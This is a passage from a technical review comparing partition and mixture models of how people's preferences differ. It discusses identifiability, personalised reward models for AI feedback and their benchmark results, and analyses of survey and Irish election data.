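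Correlations between answers are no help at all. Suppose people rate several items, K types have different average ratings, and ratings are independent within a type. The covariance between items i and j is then

Σₖ πₖ (μₖᵢ − μ̄ᵢ)(μₖⱼ − μ̄ⱼ)

where πₖ is a type's share, μₖᵢ its average rating of item i, and μ̄ᵢ the population average. The types' deviations from the average, weighted by their shares, sum to zero, so at most K − 1 of them are independent. A model with K − 1 continuous factors, in which everyone has a position on K − 1 scales, produces covariances of the same form. The imitation also works in reverse. Two equally common types at −1 and +1 have the same mean and variance as one standardised scale, and three types at the corners of an equilateral triangle can stand in for two scales. In Split and Spread, coding A as 1 and B as 0, the covariance between any two answers is 0.16.

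### When each person supplies one number

Blends can be hard to detect even when people answer with a number instead of a choice. Dharmawan and Chin (2026), in *When Is Membership Graded?*, study two types whose measurements follow bell curves. A blended person's measurement is a weighted average of one random draw from each type. The weights follow a symmetric Beta distribution with concentration c, the sum of its two parameters. When c is small, nearly everyone is close to a pure type, and as c grows, people cluster around the even blend.

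For each blended population, they construct a partition that matches its first five moments, just as Split matches the first three of Spread. When the true types are six standard deviations apart and c = 3, the matching partition's types are only 2.3 apart and somewhat wider. With fewer than about 2,600 people, no test can bring the sum of its two error rates below 50%. At c = 6, where people are more thoroughly blended, that threshold is about 77,000 people. Bringing the sum down to 5% takes between 9 and 24 times as many people.

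With samples smaller than this, the analyst's prior assumptions can decide the result. Dharmawan and Chin simulated 100 datasets of 2,000 blended people. Under the default priors of a published software package, a correctly specified analysis found single-type membership in all 100. With weaker priors it did so in none, but the estimates of c were very uncertain, with upper limits ranging from 5.5 to 907. They advise analysts to calculate the minimum sample size for a test before reporting that people are blends. Their figures are for two types and one measurement per person, and they expect several measurements to make the problem easier. The advice applies to partitions too, since clean types found in a small sample may result from the analyst's priors.

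### Why the corners can move

Sometimes the same population fits both descriptions, and then no sample, however large, can tell them apart. Split, for example, is a partition with types at 0.9 and 0.1. It is also a switching model with types at 1 and 0, in which each person is a 90/10 or 10/90 blend of the two. Both descriptions predict the same answers to any number of questions.

The general problem can be drawn as a square in which each person is a dot. Her probability of picking A on one question sets the dot's horizontal position, and her probability on another sets the vertical. If the dots fill a round patch in the middle, a switching model with three types needs a triangle that contains them all, since the types are the corners and every person must be a weighted average of them. If the corners then move away from the centre until the triangle is twice as wide, all the dots are still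 inside and none has moved, so the predictions stay the same but the weights change. Someone who was 90% one type and 5% each of the others in the small triangle is only 62% that type in the large one.

The freedom is smaller than with signed weights, where any invertible change of directions will do, but it is enough to turn a partition into a mixture. When the corners are probabilities, the sides of the square at least limit how far they can move. An analyst can pin them down in either of two ways:

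- *Assume pure people.* If at least one person belongs wholly to each type, the corners must coincide with people and the triangle can't extend past them. Dharmawan and Chin attribute this remedy to Marco and co-authors, whose model of continuous measurements has the same ambiguity.
- *Assume pure-type questions.* If each type has some answer that only it ever gives, every other type has probability zero for that answer. The corners then press against the sides of the square, and moving them outwards would require negative probabilities. This condition is called *separability*.

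These assumptions give opposite results for Split. Assuming that there are pure people makes it a partition, while assuming that only one type ever picks A and only the other ever picks B makes everyone a blend. An analyst who reports that people are 90/10 blends therefore has to defend her choice of corners as well as the fit of her model.

### Finding questions that only one type answers a certain way

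The academic who always meets her student at the nearest place has three separable rankings. She picks the alumni centre over the coffee shop only on Mondays, the library over the alumni centre only on Wednesdays, and the coffee shop over the library only on Fridays. Any one of these answers is enough to identify the ranking that produced it. Ding and colleagues use the same kind of cycle to illustrate separability, and show how to find such answers without knowing the rankings in advance.

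The algorithm splits each person's comparisons into two halves. For every possible answer in one half, it tabulates how people who gave that answer tend to respond in the other half. An answer that only one ranking can produce has that ranking's own table, while an answer that several rankings can produce has a weighted average of their tables. If we treat each table as a point in space, the answers that only one ranking can produce are the corners of the convex hull, and the algorithm can find them by looking for the points that stick out furthest. Two comparisons per person are enough, given enough people whose weights on the rankings vary in enough different ways. Without separability, meaning that each ranking has an answer only it can produce, the algorithm would need more answers from each person.

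Exact separability fails in a Mallows model because noise makes every type give every answer occasionally. Ding and colleagues therefore require only *approximate separability*, which means that each type has some answer that is at most λ times as probable under any other type, for a small λ. They argue that this is almost inevitable when items far outnumber types. With ten noiseless rankings of 100 items drawn at random, the chance that one particular ranking puts item i above item j while the other nine do the reverse is 1 in 1,024. There are 9,900 ordered pairs, so each ranking has nearly ten such pairs on average. In 1,000 simulations with λ = 0.05, all ten rankings had a suitable pair 93% of the time. Noise lowered the rate to 87% at a dispersion of 0.1 and 43% at 0.5.

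Their proof gives a much weaker guarantee than the simulations suggest. For K types and Q items, the probability of approximate separability is at least

1 − K exp(−Q / L^(2K−1))

where L is a whole number that grows with the noise and with the strictness of λ. At a dispersion of 0.1 and λ = 0.05, L is at least 3. Guaranteeing a 95% chance then takes about 100 items for two types, 1,000 for three and six billion for ten. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose.

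A more serious objection is that people's rankings aren't random. Suppose there are three types with ideal points on a single scale of length: Brief, Thorough and a middle type that likes medium length best. When they compare two lengths, everyone below some point on the scale prefers the shorter one, and everyone above it prefers the longer one. The middle type therefore always agrees with Brief or Thorough, and never gives an answer that is unique to it. Adding thousands of lengths wouldn't change this. Separability is plausible when people differ in many unrelated ways, but fails when they differ along only one dimension, as voters sometimes do.

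Films seem to be a favourable case. Ding and colleagues took ten rankings of 100 films from real ratings and simulated users who blended them. At dispersions of 0.1 and 0.2, the rankings were separable to within λ = 0.01 and 0.05 respectively, and the algorithm's error shrank towards zero as they added users. At 0.5, λ rose to 0.20 and some error remained.

### Two options or three

Many datasets have only one comparison per person, or don't record which comparisons came from the same person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that such data can fail to reveal hidden types even under a strict model of rewards. In their example, rewards are linear, and half the population has taste vector β while the other half has −β. For any comparison, the two halves' probabilities of picking A sum to one, so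 the population as a whole picks A half the time, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

Offering three options instead of two makes the models distinguishable. In the linear versions of Brief and Thorough, the rewards are −2x and 2x. When each person picks her favourite of a short, a medium and a long response, people in Brief pick short 87% of the time, medium 12% and long 2%. For people in Thorough, the percentages for short and long are swapped. The two groups together therefore pick medium 12% of the time, whereas an indifferent population would pick it a third of the time. About 30 people, giving one answer each, are enough to detect the difference.

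The reason is in how the probabilities depend on the strength of people's tastes. Write t for a person's lead of long over medium, which is negative for Brief. Between two options, she picks long with probability

½ + t/4 − t³/48 + …

which contains only odd powers of t. Opposite tastes cancel in every term. Among three options, she picks medium with probability

1 / (1 + eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ) ≈ 1/3 − t²/9

for small t. The t² can't cancel, so the population's average reveals how strongly people feel. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a 2012 theorem by Fox and co-authors that generalises this. With linear rewards, one choice among three or more options from each of infinitely many people identifies the whole distribution of tastes, if the features vary enough, tastes are independent of which options people see, and extreme tastes are rare enough.

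The paper's subtitle calls three-way preferences a necessity, which is a stronger claim than its counterexample supports. The even split in the counterexample requires people who are exact opposites in everything. Suppose everyone also values accuracy at 2 points, and the choice is between a long accurate response and a medium inaccurate one. Thorough people favor the long response by 4 points and Brief people are indifferent, so 74% of an evenly divided population picks it. If nobody cared about length, 88% would. A separate comparison that varies only accuracy shows how much people value accuracy, so single binary answers can reveal the hidden split.

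All these one-answer results depend on the assumed form of the rewards. If rewards needn't be linear, a population of identical people who mildly dislike medium length would also pick it 12% of the time. An analyst could distinguish the two populations by asking people to choose between short and medium, because the identical people would pick short 79% of the time and the mixed population 50%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Suppose a population is split evenly between the two earlier types, one favouring A by 4 points and the other favouring B by 1. It would pick A as often as if everyone favoured A by about half a point, though the average lead is 1.5 points.

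The alternative is to get many binary answers from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's choice probabilities then determine their tastes, if the comparisons vary in as many independent ways as there are features. Embeddings with thousands of dimensions would require far more comparisons than anyone will answer, unless people share a few types, as in PAL and LoRe.

They also tested three-way choices in a simulation with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, and one answer per user. The method uses EM to fit a language model to each type, then scores each personality by the model that fits it best. Going from two options to three raised accuracy from 52% to 58% for one of the opposites and from 55% to 58% for the other, but lowered it from 65% to 63% for the third personality. Models trained on plentiful data with the true labels reached 71% to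 77%. Some of the gain may be unrelated to identifiability, since choosing one of three options gives two comparisons instead of one.

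## Which model better predicts feedback on AI outputs

Researchers usually compare preference models by *held-out accuracy*, the share of choices not used in fitting that a model predicts correctly. Partition and mixture models can score almost the same on this measure even when people are blends. For example, in a model that averages ideal points, someone who is 70% Brief picks medium over short with probability 0.55, medium over long with 0.86 and short over long with 0.83. A partition model that assigns her to Brief wrongly predicts that she favors short over medium, but it predicts her more likely choice in the other two pairs. Over the three pairs it is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for a mixture model with her exact weights. For someone who is 90% Brief, both models make the same three predictions.

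If people's weights were spread evenly from pure Brief to pure Thorough, the partition model would lose four points on average. Adding two types in the middle would remove that loss, because people in this range can rank the three responses in only four ways.

When people have given few answers, the predictions may be closer still. If someone could belong to several types, a latent class model averages those types' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. After Ruth's three answers, it gives a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.27 ≈ 0.68 that she will pick medium over long. The mixture model gave 0.75. Both predict that she will pick medium, so they are equally accurate on this choice.

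A useful test therefore has to measure differences of a few points while holding everything else equal. Most published tests had other purposes, and many use simulated people designed to fit one of the two models.

### Annotators relabelled into two groups

PAL's largest reported gain was on the Reddit summaries. Chen and colleagues compared PAL with ordinary *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and with P-DPO, Li and colleagues' personalised version. PAL used ten answers from each new user.

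| Model | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no personalisation | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, individual | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL, two types | 92.8% | 91.6% |

In the version of the data where summary length determines every choice, the known users are the ten annotators who gave the most feedback, with at least 1,000 comparisons each. For the new users, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of 31 other annotators to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones, then relabelled their comparisons to match. This puts every user in one of two groups, so a partition model with the types "longer" and "shorter" could place a new user after a single answer and then predict practically all of their other choices. The test can't show that blending helps, because no user in the data is a blend.

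It is also unclear whether P-DPO represents the partition side. Chen and colleagues say it has a cluster structure for known users, which could mean one cluster per person or a weighting of several. They also say it models new users homogeneously, so the 37-point gap on new users is between a model that learned from ten of each person's answers and one that treats everybody alike. If the new users gave similar numbers of comparisons, always picking the longer summary would have been right about 70% of the time. P-DPO's 55% is well below that, which suggests it had problems besides the lack of personal information.

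On known users the gap is only 1.7 points, and the two methods differ in their language models as well as in how they describe people. PAL used a fine-tuned language model with 350 million parameters as its reward model, whereas P-DPO used a language model with 6.7 billion. The choice of language model can change accuracy by far more than 1.7 points. When Chen and colleagues put a small version of PAL-A on top of a different frozen model, its accuracy rose from 53% to 73%.

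A mixture model that predicts known users' choices well may predict new users' choices less accurately. In the same experiment, the large version of PAL-A predicted 90.0% of known users' choices but only 73.4% of new users' after ten answers, and 74.4% after a hundred. Since ninety more answers hardly helped, imprecise weights were probably not the problem. The map and the types, learned from only ten people, may have fitted those ten too closely.

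Two further tests also build in a partition. For Pick-a-Filter, Chen and colleagues split 234 users of Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between AI-generated images, into two equal groups. They then tinted some of the images so that one group appeared to prefer blue tones and the other red. When every pair contained a tinted image, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices and a single reward model predicted 75.4%. In the other test, artificial users agreed or disagreed with statements according to one assigned interest, such as art or mathematics. PAL's accuracy approached 100% as K rose to the true number of interests, given enough answers per user. Both tests show that ignoring groups reduces accuracy when groups exist, but neither compares PAL with a partition model.

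### Artificial users who are blends

Chen and colleagues also simulated people of both kinds. For people who each belonged to one of three types and made 100 comparisons, PAL predicted 72% of held-out choices when fitted with one type, 84% with two and 91% with three. For people who were blends of types, fitting several types instead of one added about 7 points. The simulations used different settings, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. But a smaller gain for blends makes sense, because blended people lie closer to the population average than pure types, and a single ideal point serves them better. The researchers fitted only PAL in both simulations and didn't force each blended user into one type, so the simulations don't measure how much a partition loses.

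PersonalLLM, a benchmark that Zollo and colleagues published in 2024, builds in the mixture assumption. Each simulated user scores responses with her own weighted blend of existing reward models. Lee and colleagues used it, together with the Reddit summaries and PRISM, to compare their method VRF with several others. All the methods used the same small language model, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the one with P-DPO. The figures average the accuracy for known and new users:

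| Model | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

On PersonalLLM, PAL and LoRe both did worse than a single reward model, although the users were blends of types. VRF, which also gives each person weights on shared types, did five points better than the single model. How a method learns the weights and types evidently matters more here than whether it allows blends.

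The most diverse users may not be very blended either. A parameter α controls their diversity, and Lee and colleagues label 0.001 "very diverse" and 0.1 "near uniform". If α is the parameter of a Dirichlet distribution, the usual choice for drawing weights, nearly every user at 0.001 has almost all of their weight on one reward model, so the population is practically a partition. VRF's lead over the single reward model is largest at 0.001, where blended users would be rarest. It shrinks from 4.9 points to 1.9 as α rises to 0.1, while the single reward model improves from 90.4% to 94.7%.

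### Tests on real participants

PRISM is better evidence because its participants came from 75 countries and gave their own judgements, many of them on controversial subjects. In the same experiment, PAL was 0.7 points more accurate than a single reward model, and LoRe was 0.1 points less accurate. The standard deviations over five runs were between 0.3 and 0.9 points, so these differences are close to noise.

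VRF's lead of 1.7 points is firmer, but blending alone doesn't explain it. After Lee and colleagues removed the step that lowers confidence when the types disagree, VRF still gave each person their own weights. But its accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below that of the single reward model.

They also scored the predicted probabilities, which can reveal differences that accuracy misses. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what the person chose (1 or 0), so lower is better. Predicting 50% every time scores 0.25. On PRISM, the single reward model scored 0.240 and VRF scored 0.224. VRF's probabilities are better, but neither model predicts a given person's choices well.

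Nobody knows how much better a model could do. If people gave the same answer to a repeated question only 55% of the time, and all comparisons were equally hard, even a perfect model would predict only about 66% of answers. An accuracy of 62% would then be close to the limit. If people were more consistent, better models of individuals could improve accuracy more.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, ran PAL and VPL independently on users of PRISM and of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. They used language models of two sizes, with 3 and 8 billion parameters:

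| Model | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 56.8% | 54.2% | 60.6% | 56.7% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 58.2% | 56.7% | 54.9% |
| Single reward model | 61.7% | 64.3% | 69.0% | 68.3% |

The 95% intervals extend about 1.7 points either way on PRISM and more than 5 on Chatbot Arena. PAL trails the single model by 5 to 12 points, but it was trained on much less data. Ryan and colleagues trained the single model on the unfiltered datasets, with about 43,500 comparisons from PRISM and 23,000 from Chatbot Arena. The filtered benchmark they used to compare the personal models has only about 16,700 from PRISM and 1,300 from Chatbot Arena, and the training portion for Chatbot Arena comes from 23 people. The result shows that a developer with plenty of anonymous feedback may gain more from one well-trained model than from a personal model that can use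 only part of the data, but it doesn't show that PAL would lose with equal data.

Ryan and colleagues' own method, SynthesizeMe, uses a person's past choices to write a short description of what she seems to want, and selects a few of those choices as examples. A language model then uses the description and examples to judge new responses. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, the examples alone raised accuracy on PRISM from 54.4% to 57.8%. Some of that gain may not come from personalization, since one person's examples can also show the judge what people in general like. When the researchers included the descriptions and examples in a reward model's training data, its accuracy differed from the ordinary single model's by less than the margin of error.

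Neither of these experiments includes a partition model, although adding one would take little work. An analyst could fit K types by hard clustering and another K with PAL or LoRe, using the same language model and data. She could then collect ten answers from each new user and compare predictions from the best single type, from membership probabilities and from blend weights. She would need both sets of types because PAL's may lie further apart than the actual groups, which would put the best single type at a disadvantage.

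### Whether individual differences help at all

A dataset can show whether a partition or a mixture better describes people's differences only if those differences help predict their choices. Eldagla and colleagues test for this with their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, which separates a shared direction from personal deviations. They fit the whole model, then set the deviations to zero and see how much accuracy drops.

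Community Alignment is a dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses, collected in five countries. The test used 200 of its English-language users, with a median of 225 comparisons each. A pretrained reward model predicted 64.0% of their held-out choices, and the new model did 3.0 points better. Removing the personal deviations from the new model changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the improvement came from the shared direction.

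A penalty that was too strong could have produced this result by keeping the deviations close to zero. The researchers therefore tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, and saw no gain from the deviations at any of them. They also looked separately at the users with the most data and found no gain for the 141 with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

For new users, Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to 140 people, froze the shared parts and learned only a deviation for each of 60 others:

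| Answers from each new user | Shared direction only | With personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The losses are about as large as the variation between runs, or somewhat larger, with no sign of a gain. Similarly, on PRISM, a direction fitted to one person predicted her choices about as well as one fitted to another person chosen at random.

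A null result like this could also mean that the method can't detect personal preferences, so the researchers tested it on data where they knew such preferences existed. They created 60 artificial users who liked some of ten qualities and disliked others, and had them all judge responses from the same pool. In 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two users preferred opposite responses. A single direction for all users predicted 52% of choices, while a direction fitted to each user predicted 91%.

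For the artificial users, Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 89% of choices with only one direction. With one direction, LoRe has to give everyone the same reward function, and it predicted 51%, about the same as guessing. LoRe also reached 89% with two directions, so the gap came from giving it too few.

In a second check, Eldagla and colleagues used PRISM's own responses and planted a preference by altering the embeddings, so that one group of users favoured a certain direction and another group favoured its opposite. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. The planted population is a partition with two types, so the method can find two opposed groups in data of roughly PRISM's size. But the planted preference was strong. Even the weaker of the two strengths tested was half the size of a typical difference between two real responses,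 so PRISM could still contain milder divisions.

Eldagla and colleagues conclude that their model could not recover useful individual differences from these data, not that people have the same preferences. They represented both datasets with embeddings from a single reward model, which may not capture what people disagree about. Their model also uses the same direction for a person on every prompt, so it could miss preferences that change with the prompt. Even with the artificial users, it matched only about half to their own planted direction better than to anyone else's.

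The experiment did not include a partition model, but its result is still relevant to partitions. With eight directions and signed weights, Reward Basis Decomposition can represent any partition into eight types with linear rewards, as well as any blend of those types. If it detects no differences between people, a more restricted model often won't either. But when data are scarce, a partition could detect a group difference that noisy individual estimates miss, because it pools people's answers. This is a serious possibility for PRISM, but less so for Community Alignment, where most users made hundreds of comparisons.

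### LoRe's published accuracies

Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce the accuracies published for LoRe. They report in a footnote, citing private correspondence with the LoRe team, that a bug in the released preprocessing code affected those figures. The code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so rejected responses reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response in every pair from the punctuation alone. Testing on new comparisons didn't reveal the bug because the held-out data had the same fault.

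After correction, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, which only matched the pretrained reward model. The correspondence is private, but anyone can check the faulty code, which is public. Lee and colleagues also got 60% when they ran LoRe on PRISM. The original accuracies are therefore no longer evidence that blends predict real people well, though LoRe's mathematics is unaffected.

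On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe did 3.2 points worse than the pretrained model. It predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised the training data. Eldagla and colleagues attribute this to weak regularisation, meaning too little penalty on extreme fits. LoRe nearly matched the pretrained model when it used one direction, which leaves less room for memorising. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about whether people's weights lie on a simplex.

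### How data collection removes disagreement

Chen and colleagues expected little disagreement in the original, untinted Pick-a-Pic data, so they gave PAL a single type (K = 1), which makes it an ordinary reward model. It still predicted 70.5% of choices, against 68.0% for PickScore, the previous best model, on images that PickScore had not trained on. The result doesn't show whether more types would have helped.

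They blame the way researchers collect feedback. Many datasets come with a strict *rubric*, instructions on what makes one response better than another. If the rubric tells annotators to choose the more accurate response and ignore length, Brief and Thorough people will give the same answers. The data then show how well people apply the rubric, and both a partition and a mixture reduce to a single type with some noise.

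Screening annotators can have the same effect. Suppose 30% of applicants are Brief and 70% Thorough, and a company gives them ten choices between a short and a long response, counts the long one as correct, and hires anyone who gets at least eight right. Practically every Thorough applicant passes and practically every Brief applicant fails, so the dataset doesn't show the sharp division in the population. Chen and colleagues add that a few users often supply a disproportionate share of the data, which leaves fewer people to learn from about how preferences vary.

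A different problem with PRISM is that participants started their own conversations, so two of them would seldom have judged the same pair of responses. A model then has to separate differences in taste from differences in the responses people saw. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this problem by having their artificial users judge a common pool of responses.

Some researchers filter comparisons to try to concentrate the disagreement. For their benchmark, Ryan and colleagues kept users with at least five comparisons and asked a language model which prompts had potential for personalisation. They then kept the comparisons on which five automated judges disagreed most. But judges may also disagree because two responses are equally good. People's choices between such responses are mostly noise, so selecting these comparisons makes every model look worse.

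MiCRo, a method by Shen and colleagues, learns several reward functions from comparisons between responses and weights them according to the prompt, not the person. For two of its training datasets, the researchers made these comparisons from ratings of separate qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. They left out pairs where every quality favoured the same response and mixed the rest together. A response can therefore win one comparison for being more helpful and lose another for being less coherent, without any two people disagreeing. Shen and colleagues report that MiCRo outperforms their baselines, which supports using more than one reward function. But a type in MiCRo can be a quality that matters more for some prompts than for others, so this result is compatible with everyone being a pure type, everyone being a blend, or everyone having the same preferences.

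## Which model better fits surveys, votes and purchases

In surveys and elections, everybody answers the same questions or ranks the same candidates, so two people's answers can't differ because they saw different options, as they can in AI feedback. But a partition and a mixture can still fit the same answers almost equally well.

### Liberals and conservatives in 1983

In the summer of 1983, the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, tested new questions on some of its respondents from the year before. Gross and Manrique-Vallier fitted a switching model to 19 of these questions, on equal opportunity, individual effort and free enterprise, using data from the 279 people who answered all 19. They reduced the answers to agree, disagree and can't decide.

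Their chosen model has three profiles, which account for 60%, 37% and 2% of responses. The smallest often answers "can't decide", and only five respondents belong mainly to it. The researchers call the other two conservative and liberal. On just five of the 19 questions is it more likely than not that the two profiles have different favourite answers:

| Statement | Conservative profile agrees | Liberal profile agrees |
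|---|---|---|
| Hard work almost always gets people what they want | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Most people who don't get ahead can only blame themselves | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Unequal chances are a big problem in this country | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| The less government does in business, the better | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Anyone willing to work hard has a good chance | 0.97 | 0.45 |

Gross and Manrique-Vallier report that one profile dominates most people's weights, but they don't count how many people are near a corner of the simplex, where one profile has all the weight. They assume that weights follow a Dirichlet distribution and estimate its concentration at 0.77, where lower values put more people near the corners. That estimate implies that about half of people have at least 90% of their weight on one profile. The share is rough, since moving the concentration by one standard deviation either way changes it to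 about 40% or 60%. The prior had an average concentration of 0.5, which puts even more people near the corners, so if anything the data moved the estimate towards blending.

Nobody could confidently say which half a given respondent belongs to. Even if the conservative and liberal profiles were known exactly, the weight estimated from all 19 answers would have a standard error of 0.33 for a person who is an even blend of the two. Most of the questions reveal little, because people who fit either profile tend to give the same answers.

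The evidence for these two profiles is also weaker than the table suggests. Gross and Manrique-Vallier fitted models with two to five profiles and chose three by inspection, since that was the smallest number at which both the liberal and the conservative profile appeared. A formal criterion that rewards fit and penalises flexibility scored the two-profile model best. In that model, one profile accounts for 97% of responses and is roughly the average of the liberal and conservative profiles, so nearly everyone has the same profile. They also tried to compare the model's predicted counts of answers with the real ones, but found this uninformative with so few people and so many questions. Nineteen questions with three answers each allow more than a billion sets of answers.

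### A partition that fits equally well

Gross and Manrique-Vallier did not fit a latent class model to the same answers. Their estimates show how close such a contest would have been. Leave out the small third profile, and let m be the average weight on the conservative profile. In a partition, everyone's weight is 0 or 1, so the variance of the weights is m(1 − m). In a mixture whose weights follow a Dirichlet distribution with concentration c, the variance is

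m(1 − m) / (1 + c)

The covariance between two answers is this variance multiplied by the gap between the profiles on each of the two questions. The variance is smaller in the mixture, so its profiles must be √(1 + c) times as far apart to produce the same covariances. With c = 0.77, that factor is 1.33.

A partition can therefore match every average and covariance in the mixture if its two profiles are about a quarter closer together than the mixture's. For example, the probabilities of agreeing that people can only blame themselves are 0.77 and 0.19 in the mixture's profiles, and would be 0.72 and 0.28 in the partition's.

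The two models also give nearly the same frequencies for longer runs of answers. The mixture implies that 12.5% of people give the conservative answer to all five questions in the table, and the partition implies 12.3%. For people who give no conservative answers, the figures are 4.0% and 3.9%. An analyst relying on these counts would need hundreds of thousands of respondents to tell the models apart. The other 14 questions would help somewhat, but on average they separate the profiles less than these five do.

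This matters for Gross and Manrique-Vallier's main argument for blending. A latent class model treats a mostly liberal person's occasional conservative answer as error. In the switching model, it reflects her "internal complexity", which agrees with the political scientist John Zaller's theory that people answer a survey question by sampling from several considerations in their minds. The theory is plausible, but the 1983 answers would look almost the same if it were wrong and the liberal profile were just less consistent. Gross and Manrique-Vallier also acknowledge as a limitation that their model attributes all dependence between answers to people's weights. Answers to two questions about business regulation may also be related simply because the questions are about the same subject.

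### Letting the data choose the number of profiles

In *Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Mixture of Products of Multinomial Distributions*, Wongkamthong (2024) applied a similar switching model to a much larger sample of 3,409 people who answered 23 questions in the 2016 edition of the same survey. The model doesn't fix the number of profiles in advance. The first profile gets a random share of the population, the second gets a random share of what remains, and so on, so there is always room for another small profile. Each person's weights then vary around these shares. Wongkamthong allowed up to 30 profiles.

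Three profiles had shares above 10%. The largest (28%) is recognisably liberal and the second (about 15%) is recognisably conservative. The third has milder answers, some closer to the liberal profile and some to the conservative one. The first two are much further apart than the liberal and conservative profiles were in 1983. Wongkamthong links this to the choice of questions, since the 1983 ones concerned values that most Americans share. If the profiles were known exactly, the standard error for someone evenly divided between the liberal and conservative profiles would be 0.14, less than half the 1983 figure.

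Wongkamthong counts a profile as part of a person's make-up if its weight is more than 10%. By that rule, 34% of people draw on one profile, 30% on two and 24% on three. These figures are weaker evidence of blending than they seem, because some people with only one profile will appear to have two. Each weight is an average over all its plausible values under the model, and none of those values can be negative. If 0 and 0.3 are both plausible, the average can exceed 10% even when the true weight is 0. Wongkamthong fitted no latent class model that could show how many people this affects.

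The milder profile also counts somewhat against the simplest kind of mixture, in which everyone in the middle switches between the liberal and conservative profiles. The fitted model has separate profiles for people in the middle. The liberal profile is the largest component for 32% of people and the conservative one for 17%, so about half the population draws most heavily on some other profile.

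The number of other profiles is uncertain. When Wongkamthong reran the analysis from different random starting points, he found between three and five large profiles. When he deleted 30% of the answers to 12 questions and repeated the analysis, he found between three and seven. The liberal and conservative profiles appeared every time, though in rare cases with different starting points the liberal one split into two similar profiles. He acknowledges that models of this kind can produce small spurious profiles and don't reliably find the true number even with unlimited data, and he advises against relying on them alone to count profiles.

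### Voting blocs in Ireland

Votes show people's preferences more directly than answers to questions about values do, especially where voters rank the candidates, as in Irish presidential elections. In *A Mixture of Experts Model for Rank Data*, Gormley and Murphy (2008) analysed an opinion poll taken about a month before the 1997 election, which had five candidates. Of the 1,100 respondents, they left out the 17 who did not intend to vote.

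Their model partitions voters into blocs. A bloc's support for a candidate is the probability that a member ranks that candidate first. Later choices follow the same proportions among the candidates who remain. If a bloc's support were 0.5 for Mary McAleese, 0.3 for Mary Banotti and 0.2 for Adi Roche, a member would rank them in that order with probability 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.30. The full model also allows for voters taking less care over their lower preferences, but the estimates showed no sign of this.

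The "mixture of experts" in the title means that a voter's characteristics affect her membership probabilities. From the published estimates, the youngest voters who are dissatisfied with the government have a 43% chance of belonging to the bloc that favours Roche, a liberal candidate. For the oldest voters who are satisfied with it, the chance is below 1%. Gormley and Murphy call this a "soft" partition, but the softness is uncertainty about which bloc a voter belongs to. (The same pair also developed a blended model for rankings, and that is the one with a Dirichlet prior in the table of ranking models by Ding and colleagues, whose reference list gives the partition paper instead.)

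To choose the number of blocs, Gormley and Murphy used the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), in a form where higher is better:

BIC = 2 × log-likelihood − (number of parameters) × log(number of voters)

With 1,083 voters, each extra parameter has to raise the first term by about 7 to be worth including. The models compared had one to five blocs and used different combinations of voter characteristics. The best model had four blocs and used age and satisfaction with the government. The runner-up had three blocs, used only age and scored 8 points lower, while the best five-bloc model scored 22 points lower. No model with a single bloc ranked in the top five.

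This is evidence of differences between voters, but the four blocs depend heavily on the information about voters' age and satisfaction. When Gormley and Murphy had earlier analysed the same Irish poll using only the rankings, they found two blocs, one of which supported all the candidates equally and so collected voters who fit nowhere else. Adding age and satisfaction doubled the number of blocs, so the rankings alone can't have separated them clearly. By contrast, when Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter simulated 200 points in two clearer clusters, one mostly female and the other mostly male, adding sex to the model didn't move any point to a different cluster.

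The blocs were also partly temporary. Roche's support collapsed during the campaign, and an analysis of the exit poll found no bloc corresponding to hers.

Gormley and Murphy say that their blended model finds more extreme voting blocs than the partition does because it lets voters belong partly to several blocs. The √(1 + c) factor predicts more extreme blocs whether or not voters really are blends. Gormley and Murphy report no score comparing the two models on this poll.

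One ranking per voter also provides little data for estimating each voter's blend. A complete ranking of five candidates involves only four successive choices, and Irish voters can stop earlier. *A variational EM method for mixed membership models with multivariate rank data* (Wang, Matsueda and Erosheva, 2017) extends blended models to people who each provide several rankings. It uses Eurobarometer 34.1, a European survey about policy priorities on drugs, alcohol and AIDS. The method also estimates the size of each subgroup, which earlier methods for single rankings did not. The subgroups broadly match the division between left and right. This makes the result easier to believe, but a partition into left and right would also produce recognisable groups.

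### Predicting how people rate films

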